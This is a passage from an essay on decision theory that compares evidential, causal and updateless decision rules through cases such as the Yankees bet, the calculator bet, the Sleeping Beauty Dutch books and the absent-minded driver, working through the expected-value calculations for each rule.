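Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70.

Just before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games announces whether she will win her bet. He doesn't say which team will win. If Mary follows EDT, she now compares these payoffs:

| Announcement | Back the Yankees | Back the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| She will win her bet | +$1 | +$2 |
| She will lose her bet | −$2 | −$1 |

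The Red Sox bet is $1 better in both rows, so she always makes it and loses an average of $0.70 a game. If she had ignored the announcements and always backed the Yankees, she would have gained an average of $0.70 a game.

The table doesn't show how often Mary will be in each row. She hears good news before 90% of games if she always backs the Yankees, but before only 10% if she always backs the Red Sox. As with the letter, what she observes depends on two unrelated things, her bet and the winning team. An updateless EDT agent compares the policies of always backing one team. Under the prior, always backing the Yankees has an expected value of +$0.70 and always backing the Red Sox has −$0.70, so the agent backs the Yankees and avoids the loss.

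### Whether a causal bettor stays with the Yankees

Arntzenius says that a CDT agent will back the Yankees after either announcement. In his calculation, the agent still gives the Yankees a 90% chance after hearing that it will lose its bet, because he assumes in a footnote that the agent doesn't know it is a causal decision theorist and has no beliefs about which bet it will make. If it does have such beliefs, the announcement is evidence about the game.

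Let b be the agent's probability, after it hears that it will lose, that it will back the Yankees. It loses only by backing the wrong team, so its probability that the Yankees will win is 1 − b. The bets are then worth:

Yankees: (1 − b) × $1 − b × $2 = $1 − $3b.

Red Sox: b × $2 − (1 − b) × $1 = $3b − $1.

The Yankees bet is better only if b is below one third. An agent that thought both bets equally likely before the announcement now has b = 10%, which gives Arntzenius's figures of +$0.70 and −$0.70. But as it decides to back the Yankees, b rises towards 100% and the Red Sox bet becomes better. If it switches, b falls and the Yankees bet is better again. An agent that has seen itself back the Yankees in game after game will have this problem from the start, because b is already above one third if the agent was more than about 82% sure of backing them before the announcement.

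Once the agent hears that it will win, it instead has reason to make whichever bet it is confident of making. The Yankees bet is better if b is above two thirds, and the Red Sox bet is better if b is below two thirds.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), examines both patterns. In one of his cases, an agent can flip a white coin, which pays nothing either way, or a black coin, which pays $90 on heads, costs $90 on tails, and lands heads two thirds of the time. An oracle says that whichever coin the agent flips will land tails. If the agent expects to flip the white coin, the oracle's statement is no evidence about the black one, and flipping the black coin would be worth $30 on average. If the agent expects to flip the black coin, it expects to lose $90. A CDT agent should flip the black coin only if its probability of doing so is below one quarter, so being confident that it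 will flip either coin gives it a reason to flip the other. The Yankees problem has this structure when the news is bad.

In another of Gallow's cases, a pauper is about to go into battle. Armour would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90% but cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he expects to buy the armour, he should think it will probably save his life, but if he expects to go without, he should think it unnecessary. As when Mary hears good news, a CDT agent therefore has reason to do whatever it already expects to do.

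Gallow thinks this sensitivity to self-prediction is a real fault in CDT, but an old one that also arises with ordinary predictors. He still thinks CDT is right about what each act would achieve, and he suggests looking at the choice as a better-informed friend would. A friend who knew that the Red Sox would win would see a Yankees bettor lose $2 when she could have gained $2.

If CDT agents do change their bets, the predictor can't always make a true announcement. Suppose an agent backs the Yankees when it hears that it will win and the Red Sox when it hears that it will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, both announcements would be false, because the agent would back the Yankees and lose after hearing that it will win, and back the Red Sox and win after hearing that it will lose. The opposite rule fails in the same way when the Yankees are going to win. The predictor can be right every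 time only about bettors who ignore him, so the problem gives a definite value only to the two constant policies that the updateless agent compared.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, also argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when a person can coherently believe that an act affects the past. Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts.

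Mary clearly loses, since always backing the Red Sox earns $1.40 a game less than always backing the Yankees. It is less clear that a CDT agent would make the $0.70, because Arntzenius gets that result only by assuming that the agent has no beliefs about its own bets. XOR blackmail is the stronger case against updating EDT, because a CDT agent refuses to pay regardless of what it expects itself to do.

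### Revealing a coin toss

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which the agent's choice can give away what it has seen. Chooser sees a fair coin land and then publicly picks Up or Down. Demon, who can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed, and his only aim is to guess correctly. Before the game he has forecast, with almost perfect accuracy, what Chooser would pick on heads and on tails. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

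| Coin | Choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

If Demon expects Up whichever way the coin lands, he learns nothing about the coin from Chooser's pick and guesses at random. If he expects Up on heads and Down on tails, he can infer from the pick how the coin landed.

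On heads, Up is better whatever Demon does. When an EDT agent sees tails, it treats its choice as evidence of the forecast. If it picks Up, Demon has almost certainly foreseen this and must guess at random, so Up is worth (40 + 28) / 2 = 34. If it picks Down, Demon has foreseen that and will guess tails, so Down is worth 44. The EDT agent therefore picks Down on tails, and its policy averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42. An agent that always picks Up averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

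The EDT agent gains 10 on tails by picking Down. But because it would do this, its choice of Up on heads reveals how the coin landed, and its payoff on heads falls from an average of 220 to 40. As in counterfactual mugging, an agent that has conditioned on tails doesn't count the 180 its policy loses on heads.

Weatherson compares EDT with a causal theory that Gallow has defended, on which Chooser always picks Up. A plain CDT agent, by contrast, picks Up on tails if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that Demon forecast Up for tails. According to Weatherson, the theory that Arntzenius proposes in *No Regrets* agrees with EDT here, so its followers would also average 42. The game therefore shows that EDT does worse than some causal theories, but not all, in expectation before the fair coin is tossed.

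Weatherson doesn't consider updateless EDT, but an agent following it always picks Up. That policy is worth 127, compared with 42 for Up on heads and Down on tails, 14 for Down on heads and Up on tails, and 11 for always picking Down.

Changing one payoff separates updateless EDT from both theories that Weatherson compares. If we replace the 400 with a positive number x, Gallow's theory still leads Chooser to pick Up every time, for an average of (108 + x) / 4, while the EDT agent still averages 42. The EDT agent therefore does better if x is below 60. The two agents differ only in what they do on tails, and neither considers x when making that choice. An updateless EDT agent does consider x, and on tails it picks Up if x is above 60 and Down if x is below 60.

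### Paying for less informative bad news

David Lewis wrote in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because an EDT agent may act to get good news about matters it can't affect. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right, but that his example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it. They point out that functional decision theory also favours one-boxing, for reasons unrelated to managing the news.

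Their own example needs no outside predictor. Captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before he finds out, they put him through two rounds and erase his memory in between. In each round they show him a light that is either red or green. It is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees a red light, he may pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is also red. He is certain that he'll make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

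The first version of the case raises disputed questions about how to count repeated experiences, so Isaacs and Levinstein also give a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, in random order. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If he isn't someone who pays, his probability of torture is 0.45 / 0.5, or 90%. If he is someone who pays, it is 0.4725 / 0.545, or about 86.7%. An EDT agent that cares far more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays.

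Paying makes a red light weaker evidence of tails. It raises the chance of seeing a dim red light at some point from 90% to 94.5% if the coin landed tails, and from 10% to 14.5% if it landed heads, a much larger proportional increase. But the coin landed before John saw anything, so paying makes him no safer. CDT and functional decision theory agents both keep their money.

An updateless EDT agent also keeps its money. Under his prior, John faces a 50% chance of torture whether or not he is disposed to pay, and a policy of paying when he sees red costs him $1.09 on average over the two rounds. Seeing red is a collider, like the termite letter, so the coin and his policy are unrelated until he conditions on it.

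Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each migraine. For an extra fee, the company will also send her false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. An EDT agent wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance, since she would have just as many migraines either way. But after a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John can't remember whether he has paid before, and paying now is evidence that he has.

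They consider this worse for EDT than cases where an EDT agent pays to avoid information. Paying $1 not to see into Newcomb's opaque box at least prevents a later choice that the agent now expects to regret, whereas John's dollar doesn't protect him from anything. They also think their case is stronger than XOR blackmail, because John only needs to predict himself and he tampers directly with the signal.

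### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski's possible exception begins with the smoking lesion problem, a traditional argument for CDT. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent supposedly abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Demski objects that the story is inconsistent. If EDT agents with the lesion don't smoke, the lesion doesn't make them more likely to smoke, so smoking isn't evidence of the lesion.

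His replacement has two kinds of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers get 10 units of utility from smoking, and the others lose 1 unit because of the expense. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values its own destruction at −100. The robots use their utility functions to calculate what to do, but the part of each robot that stores its beliefs can't inspect the utility function, so a robot can find out what it likes only from what it does. All of them also occasionally smoke at random, as an experiment.

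A CDT smoke-lover smokes, because smoking adds 10 and has no effect on the hunter. For an EDT smoke-lover, smoking is evidence that it is on the list. If smoke-lovers smoked freely, the evidence would be strong enough to deter them. If they smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence at all and they would start. They settle at a rate only slightly above the random one, about 1.5 times as high when the two kinds of robot are equally common. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so an EDT smoke-lover values smoking at 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50. It values not smoking at 0.5 × (−100) = −50, so it is indifferent. Nearly all EDT smoke-lovers die without having smoked, with a utility of −100, while CDT smoke-lovers die with −90.

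Demski argues that being updateless doesn't help a robot that has never known its utility function. An agent that observed the letter or the announcement could go back to the beliefs it had before that observation. The robot has no earlier, more useful beliefs to go back to, and its choice of policy would be evidence about what it likes, just as its choice of act is.

Several readers disputed the example in the comments. One suggested that the robots could adopt a policy that consults their true utility function, but Demski answered that the robots that dislike smoking would avoid such a policy because it might make them smoke. Another reader objected that an EDT smoke-lover's calculation is inconsistent, because it gives some probability to being the other kind of robot but uses a smoke-lover's utilities throughout. The same reader changed the payoffs so that smoking was worth 10 to a smoke-lover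 that the hunter would kill and −90 to one that he would spare. An EDT smoke-lover then smokes and gets 10. A CDT smoke-lover with even odds of being either kind expects −40 from smoking and abstains. A third reader thought abstaining was correct in that case, because the robot knows so little about itself.

Demski concedes that his robots are badly designed and says he has no example without this defect. The case shows that updateless EDT can do worse than CDT when an agent can't form beliefs about something that drives its decisions. Whether this ever happens to a reasonably designed agent remains open.

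### The argument from riches

Evidentialists often support EDT by asking why, if causal decision theorists are so rational, they aren't rich. In Ahmed and Price's version of the argument, one-boxers get a higher average return than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Defenders of CDT have answered this argument for EDT with cases where EDT does worse. Arntzenius uses the Yankees case to dismiss the argument. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that prisoners who pay are tortured exactly as often as prisoners who don't, and are poorer. Weatherson says he is arguing only against this way of supporting EDT, not against EDT itself, since for almost any two theories someone can find one problem where the first does better and another where the second does.

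The evidentialist can answer that these comparisons include people who aren't in the agent's situation. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* reports a version of this answer from Arif Ahmed, who holds that what is foreseeable, in the relevant sense, depends only on the evidence the agent has when it chooses. Once Mary knows that she will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and $1 from the Yankees. The same standard favours paying after the termite letter. Once the homeowner has the letter, the 1% chance of termites no longer applies, because everyone who receives the letter and refuses turns out to have termites, and everyone who pays turns out not to. The figures of −$10,990 and −$10,000 include many people who never heard from the predictor, and she knows that she isn't one of them.

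The answer is consistent, but it makes the argument from riches much weaker. Schwarz points out that judging rules by their expected payoff given the evidence and the act amounts to judging them by whether they agree with EDT. Results matter, in his view, only between agents that face the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what makes choices the same. Ahmed groups agents by what they know. Schwarz groups them by the facts they can't control. Supporters of functional decision theory group together everyone who faces the same general kind of problem. The termite letter comes out differently depending on the grouping:

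| Who counts as facing the same choice | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has received the letter | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Everyone with the letter and a sound house | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Everyone with the letter and termites | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Everyone the predictor considers writing to | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |

With a perfect predictor, some of these figures describe people who don't exist, such as a refuser with a letter and a sound house. An evidentialist will object to counting these figures, and a causal decision theorist will reply that they show what refusing would have brought about. Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his grouping, and thinks nobody else has one either. Adam Bales also concludes, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021),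 a fictional two-boxer decides that the mark of a rational agent is how much wealth its choices create over the long run, not how much it ends up with.

An updateless agent can use the argument more freely, because it already ranks policies by their average outcome over everyone the prior includes. Weatherson criticizes theories that evaluate each choice only by what can still follow from it, and he leaves open whether other theories can appeal to riches. An updating evidentialist can still say that the homeowner should pay once the letter has come, but must also accept that, before any letter came, the homeowner would have spent up to $990 to make herself unable to pay.

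## Counting the same evidence twice

An EDT agent pays after the termite letter because conditioning on the letter makes its policy look connected to the termites. Updating can also cost an EDT agent money when many agents choose alike and it cares how all of them fare. The agent uses the same observation twice, first to raise its probability for a hypothesis and then again by counting more agents as sharing its choice if that hypothesis is true. A CDT agent uses the observation once and declines bets that the EDT agent accepts at a loss.

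### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a bet on a mathematical statement X, such as "this large number is a quadratic residue modulo that one". The agent can't work out whether X is true and gives it a 50% chance. It has a calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. After the calculator displays "true", the agent may take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

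A CDT agent conditions on the display, becomes 99% confident of X, and works out what its own bet is worth:

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

It declines. Christiano then supposes that the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face this same bet, each with its own calculator. The agent cares about the total that all the copies win, and every copy that sees "true" will choose as it does. An updating EDT agent also becomes 99% confident of X, but it values accepting by what all these copies would get:

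If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and bet. Together they win $0.99N.

If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and bet. Together they lose $1,000 × 0.01N = $10N.

Value of accepting after updating = 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = +$0.88N.

The EDT agent therefore accepts. With the prior of 50%, the same policy is a bad one:

V(bet on seeing "true") = 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.505N.

V(decline) = $0.

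The EDT agent falls about $4.5N short of the best available ex ante value, and the CDT agent achieves it. The CDT agent calculates a value of −$9.01 per bettor, which is the ex ante value of betting divided by the average number of bettors. On average half the N copies see "true" and bet, so the ex ante value is 0.5N × (−$9.01) = −$4.505N.

An agent that is 99% sure of X should risk at most $99 to win $1. The updating EDT agent would risk up to $9,801, as if it were 99.99% sure, because it counts the display twice, once in giving X a probability of 99% and again in counting the copies that bet (0.99N if X is true, 0.01N if it is false). Christiano keeps the count of copies, because an EDT agent that cares about everyone whose choice matches its own has to add up their results, but he drops the conditioning on the display. In his view, an EDT agent should calculate with its prior, and "updating"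 describes what that calculation then does with the evidence. Being updateless is then part of using EDT properly, at least for an agent with these values.

### What the loss depends on

The EDT agent accepts only if several assumptions hold together. The table shows what it calculates when we drop them one at a time.

| Change to the case | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +$0.88N | Accept |
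| The agent cares only about its own money | −$9.01 | Decline |
| The agent has no copies | −$9.01 | Decline |
| Its choice is no evidence about the other copies' choices | −$9.01 | Decline |
| All the copies read one shared calculator | −$9.01N | Decline |
| Each copy bets on a different statement, and half the statements are true | About −$4.5N | Decline |
| The agent uses its prior instead of updating | −$4.505N | Decline |

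A shared calculator removes the problem because the number of bettors no longer depends on whether X is true. If each copy has its own statement, some win and some lose in every case, and the agent can predict the total almost exactly. A mathematical statement suits the example because it has the same truth value for every copy.

The copies' choices needn't match perfectly. Suppose that when the agent accepts, its probability that each other copy with the same display also accepts rises by c. If N is 1,000, the agent accepts whenever c is above about 1%, because small effects on many copies add up.

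It matters more which copies count as choosing alike. So far, only the copies that see "true" have counted. Suppose the copies that see "false" can bet against X on the same terms, and the agent thinks they too will follow their calculators if it does. Then, whether or not X is true, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000. The total is −$9.01N, so the EDT agent declines even after updating.

The argument also rests on an assumption about values. Christiano imagines two copies, A and B, in separate worlds. Copy A can press a button that costs it $1 and gives B $2, and nothing happens if B presses. If neither copy knows which it is, both press. Once a copy sees the letter "A", whether it presses depends on whether it cares about B. He regards caring about B as a question of what the agent values, so his argument doesn't show that a selfish agent must be updateless.

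### Rules for beliefs about oneself

The calculation gave X a 99% chance after the display, but in a universe with many copies this isn't automatic. Some copy sees "true" whether or not X is true, so the existence of such a copy is hardly evidence about X. What the agent learns is that it is itself a copy that sees "true". Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), compares three rules for learning from facts like this. Each multiplies the prior probability of a possible world by a weight:

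Self-indication assumption (SIA): the number of observers in that world who have the agent's evidence.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a broad reference class, the probability of the agent's evidence in a given world is the number of observers with that evidence divided by the total number of observers in that world.

SSA with a minimal reference class: 1 if anyone in that world has the agent's evidence, and 0 otherwise.

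In the calculator case, the odds on X are 0.99N to 0.01N under SIA and 0.99 to 0.01 under broad SSA, so both rules give X a 99% chance. Under minimal SSA the odds are 1 to 1, which leaves X at 50%, so an EDT agent that uses this rule computes an expected value of −$4.505N and declines the bet.

An agent that uses minimal SSA still isn't updateless, because it discards worlds that contain no observer with its evidence. In counterfactual mugging, it discards the heads branch after seeing tails and refuses to pay, unless the predictor's forecast of it is itself an observer who sees tails.

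### Buying a ticket and copying the winner

One of Christiano's readers described a lottery that makes the combination of SIA and EDT look worse. A ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of paying $100. The agent cares only about how much money a certain charity gets, and it can cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it likes. It can give the charity its $10, or it can "buy and copy", which means buying a ticket and, if the ticket wins, creating 1,000 copies with exactly the evidence the agent has now.

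If the agent follows this plan and wins, 1,001 observers have its present evidence. If it loses, only one does. SIA therefore gives:

P(win | buy and copy, present evidence) = (0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 91%.

An EDT agent with these beliefs expects the plan to raise $91 for the charity, compared with $10 for donating at once. Under its prior, the plan raises 0.01 × $100 = $1 in expectation, which is $9 less than donating. A CDT agent that uses SIA doesn't buy a ticket. If it is the original, a ticket trades $10 for an expected $1, and if it is a copy, the draw is already over and its choice can't affect the prize.

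There is only one prize, so the agent isn't adding up its copies' winnings as it does in the calculator case. Its plan to make copies is evidence that a winner would have many counterparts, and under SIA, this is also evidence that it has won. John does something similar when he pays a dollar to make a red light less alarming. Broad SSA gives nearly the same answer as SIA if the world contains many other observers. Minimal SSA leaves the chance of winning at 1%, and the agent donates its $10.

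### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Philosophers usually test these rules on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Halfers answer one half, because she knew she would wake at least once either way. Thirders answer one third, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. SIA makes Beauty a thirder, and minimal SSA makes her a halfer.

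A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs $15 and pays $30 on tails. At each awakening he sells her one that costs $10 and pays $20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair, and would be keen to buy on slightly better terms. She loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (−$15 + $10) or tails ($15 − $10 − $10).

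A halfer who follows EDT refuses the waking bet. She assumes that on tails she makes the same choice at both awakenings, so she values the bet at 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5. A thirder who follows CDT also refuses, because she values it at (1/3) × $10 − (2/3) × $10 = −$3.33.

Bets adapted from Rachael Briggs catch thirders who follow EDT. In a version with round numbers, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and the waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50. When Beauty wakes, she gives tails a two-thirds chance and also counts the $6 twice:

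(1/3) × (−$19) + (2/3) × (2 × $6) = +$1.67.

She accepts and loses $2 however the coin lands. She gets $17 − $19 on heads and −$14 + $12 on tails. Her extra awakening on tails both raises her probability for tails and doubles her stake on it. This is the calculator mistake with two copies instead of N.

Briggs proved that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are both immune to Dutch books in problems of this kind, as Conitzer (2015) recounts in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Each counts the number of awakenings once, the CDT thirder in her probabilities and the EDT halfer in her payoffs. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) includes a defence of halfers along these lines, which holds that Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss only for halfers who follow CDT, and that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's situation.

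Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that the bets show anyone to be irrational. In a two-player game of this kind, CDT agents paired with each other lose $5, while EDT agents paired with each other gain $5 on average. But a CDT agent with a CDT partner would have expected to lose $15 if she alone had held back. She did the best she could with the partner she had, and two-boxers defend their choice in much the same way. A thirder who follows EDT can't use this defense, because she counted on her other awakening choosing as she did.

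### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information each time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs bets that guarantee a loss for EDT agents, whether they are halfers or thirders. In this version, Beauty wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. One fair coin decides whether her room on Monday is white or black. Another decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. A bookmaker offers two kinds of bet.

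The grey bet, on Sunday: it costs 20 and pays 42 if the Tuesday room is grey.

The opposite bet, offered at each awakening in a white or black room, costs 24 and pays 33 if the Tuesday room has the opposite colour.

| | Tuesday room grey (50%) | Tuesday room opposite (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grey bet on Sunday | +22 | −20 |
| Opposite bet on Monday | −24 | +9 |
| Opposite bet on Tuesday | Not offered | +9 |
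| Total | −2 | −2 |

CDT and EDT agents both take the grey bet, since its expected value is 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = +1. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities are equally likely: white on Monday with grey to follow, white on Monday with black to follow, and white on Tuesday after black on Monday. Halfers and thirders agree on these probabilities, because each remaining sequence of rooms contains exactly one white awakening. There is therefore a two-thirds chance that one day's room is white and the other's is black.

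A CDT agent values the opposite bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2 and declines. An EDT agent reasons that nothing distinguishes white from black except the colour, so if she accepts here she also accepts in the black room. That doubles her gain if there is a black room:

(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4.

She accepts in both colours and always loses 2. Under her prior, taking the opposite bet whenever the bookmaker offers it has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. The best policy is to take only the grey bet, which is worth +1, or 3 more than what she gets.

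Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased sample. In one of the four sequences, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday. Accepting in the black room loses her 24 in that sequence and gains her nothing. When she sees white, she rules out that sequence, so she counts the benefits of accepting in black rooms but not this loss. CDT agents in white rooms ignore black rooms, so the omission doesn't affect them.

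The argument requires Beauty's choices in white rooms to be evidence about her choices in black ones. An EDT agent who denied this would value the bet at −2 and refuse it. Conitzer finds the denial unreasonable, because if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. Separate parts of Beauty's brain might handle white and black rooms, but a scan could equally show that colour has no influence on her decisions, and one such case is enough to be a problem for EDT. The evidence can also be fairly weak, since Beauty takes the bet if accepting in white raises her probability of accepting in black by more than a third.

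Her loss doesn't depend on the bookmaker knowing more than she does, either. He needs to know only the colour of the room, so he could sleep and forget along with her. She would accept the bets even if he explained his whole strategy on Sunday.

The case doesn't require memory loss. Conitzer replaces the two days with two people, White and Black, who share a bank account and can't communicate. There is a 25% chance that only White wakes, a 25% chance that only Black wakes and a 50% chance that both do. When White wakes, White therefore assigns a two-thirds chance to Black being awake, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. Conitzer admits that a joint loss by two people is less clearly irrational than a loss by one person. Rational players can both do badly in the prisoner's dilemma, but unlike White and Black, they want different things.

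He concludes that the bets seriously undermine EDT. They certainly work against every EDT agent that updates on the colour, including one that uses minimal SSA. But an updateless EDT agent compares −3 for accepting in both colours, −1.5 for accepting in only one and 0 for declining, so it declines and keeps the +1.

### Two unproved propositions

A mathematical proof can replace the coloured room. Another of Christiano's readers considers two propositions, Y1 and Y2, which have independent 50% chances of being true. X is the claim that both are true, so its prior probability is 25%. One group of copies tries to prove Y1 and an equally large group tries to prove Y2. Everyone who tries to prove a true proposition succeeds, and nobody has time to try both.

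Suppose the agent proves Y1. Its probability for X rises to 50%. It may now take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1.50 if X is false. Treating each group as one person, the three calculations are:

CDT after the proof: 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.25.

EDT after the proof: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = +$0.25.

By the prior: 0.25 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.25.

The EDT agent doubles the winnings because if X is true, the other group has proved Y2 and bets as well. If X is false, the other group has proved nothing and doesn't bet. The prior calculation includes a 50% chance that exactly one of the propositions is true, in which case one group loses $1.50.

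As with the coloured rooms, the agent must treat people with different evidence as choosing alike. If its choice were evidence only about copies that had also proved Y1, both payoffs would come from one group, and it would decline. To get something close to a Dutch book, the reader adds a bet before the proof. It pays $1.10 if the agent's own proposition is true and X is false, and costs $1 if X is true. After the proof, the agent accepts a second bet that wins $0.70 if X is true and loses $1.20 if X is false. Overall, the agent never gains. It loses $0.30 if X is true, loses $0.10 if only its own proposition is true, and breaks even if its own proposition is false.

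The example raises the awkward possibility that an EDT agent shouldn't update even on mathematics. Its inventor thinks the argument is weaker here than for ordinary evidence, because the situation is rarer and he sees no mathematical version of the "buy and copy" lottery. But the calculation would be the same if Y1 and Y2 were claims about two cosmological constants and the groups ran experiments, because the result depends on which agents choose alike, not on whether the evidence is mathematical.

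### The absent-minded driver

The same conflict arises when one person makes the same choice twice. In a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver must leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. If he turns off at the first exit, he ends up on a frightening road, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1.

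He can't plan to do different things at the two exits, but he can randomise. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the ex ante value is:

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is largest where 4 − 6p = 0. The best policy is therefore to continue with probability p = 2/3, which gives a value of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

Now suppose he is at an exit, follows EDT and uses SIA. He takes his choice of p to hold at both exits, and he weights each route by the number of exits it includes. The frightening road gets weight (1 − p) × 1, the route home p(1 − p) × 2, and the route to the motel p² × 2. These weights sum to 1 + p, so his expected utility is:

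[2p(1 − p) × 4 + 2p² × 1] / (1 + p) = 2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p).

His expected payoff is highest when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, so p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. He expects about 1.67 from continuing with this probability and only 1.60 from continuing with probability 2/3. But under the prior, the expected payoff of his chosen policy is 4 × 0.5275 − 3 × 0.5275² = 1.28, about 0.06 less than that of the best policy. The worst route, leaving at the first exit, passes only one exit, so it gets half the weight of the other routes relative to its prior probability, and he is too willing to risk it.

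A supporter of 0.53 can point out that the driver learns at an exit that he hasn't already turned off. But like the homeowner with the termite letter, he foresaw what he would learn, and he still ranked 2/3 highest. An EDT driver with minimal SSA rules out no routes, because every route includes an exit, so he maximises V(p) and continues with probability 2/3.

A CDT driver with SIA can also end up at 2/3. He holds fixed what he would do at the other exit. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the first exit for certain and the second two thirds of the time. SIA then gives him a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of being at the first exit now, and 0.4 of being at the second:

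Turn off now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

Continue now: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. For any other p, he compares 4p / (1 + p) for turning off with (4 − 2p) / (1 + p) for continuing. Continuing is better if p is below 2/3 and turning off is better if p is above it, so 2/3 is his only equilibrium, the only policy he has no reason to change.

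### When a causal agent can reach the best policy

Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this result for what she calls memoryless environments, where an agent repeatedly observes something and acts, but can't remember earlier rounds. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each act given each observation. She showed that if a policy has the highest ex ante value, then every act the agent might take under it is optimal for a CDT agent that uses SIA and holds the rest of the policy fixed.

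The proof considers a small change. On observation o, shift a little probability ε from act a to act b. Let f(s) be the expected number of times the agent is in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking a there once and otherwise following the policy. To a first approximation, the ex ante value changes by:

ε × Σ f(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)], summed over the states s in which the agent sees o.

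SIA makes the probability of each such state proportional to f(s), so the sum is a positive constant times the advantage that a CDT agent with SIA sees in b over a. If the sum were positive, the shift would raise the ex ante value, and the original policy couldn't have been the best. For the driver, f is 1 at the first exit and p at the second, so the sum for continuing over turning off is (4 − 3p) + p × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V(p).

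The converse is false. If the payoffs are instead 1 for turning off at the first exit, 0 for turning off at the second, and 2 for passing both, always continuing gets 2. But a driver who expects always to turn off is sure that he is at the first exit, and he thinks that if he continued now, he would turn off at the next exit and get 0. So he turns off and gets 1. A CDT agent with SIA can keep following this policy because it considers changing only one of its choices at a time. An updateless agent compares whole policies, so it continues. An updating EDT agent with SIA also continues, because it expects to make the same choice at both exits.

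Problems with predictors fit the theorem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging runs such a copy when the coin lands heads, and shows the copy tails. An agent that sees tails then has a 50% chance of being the copy. A CDT agent values paying at 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950, the same figure the updateless agent gets from its prior.

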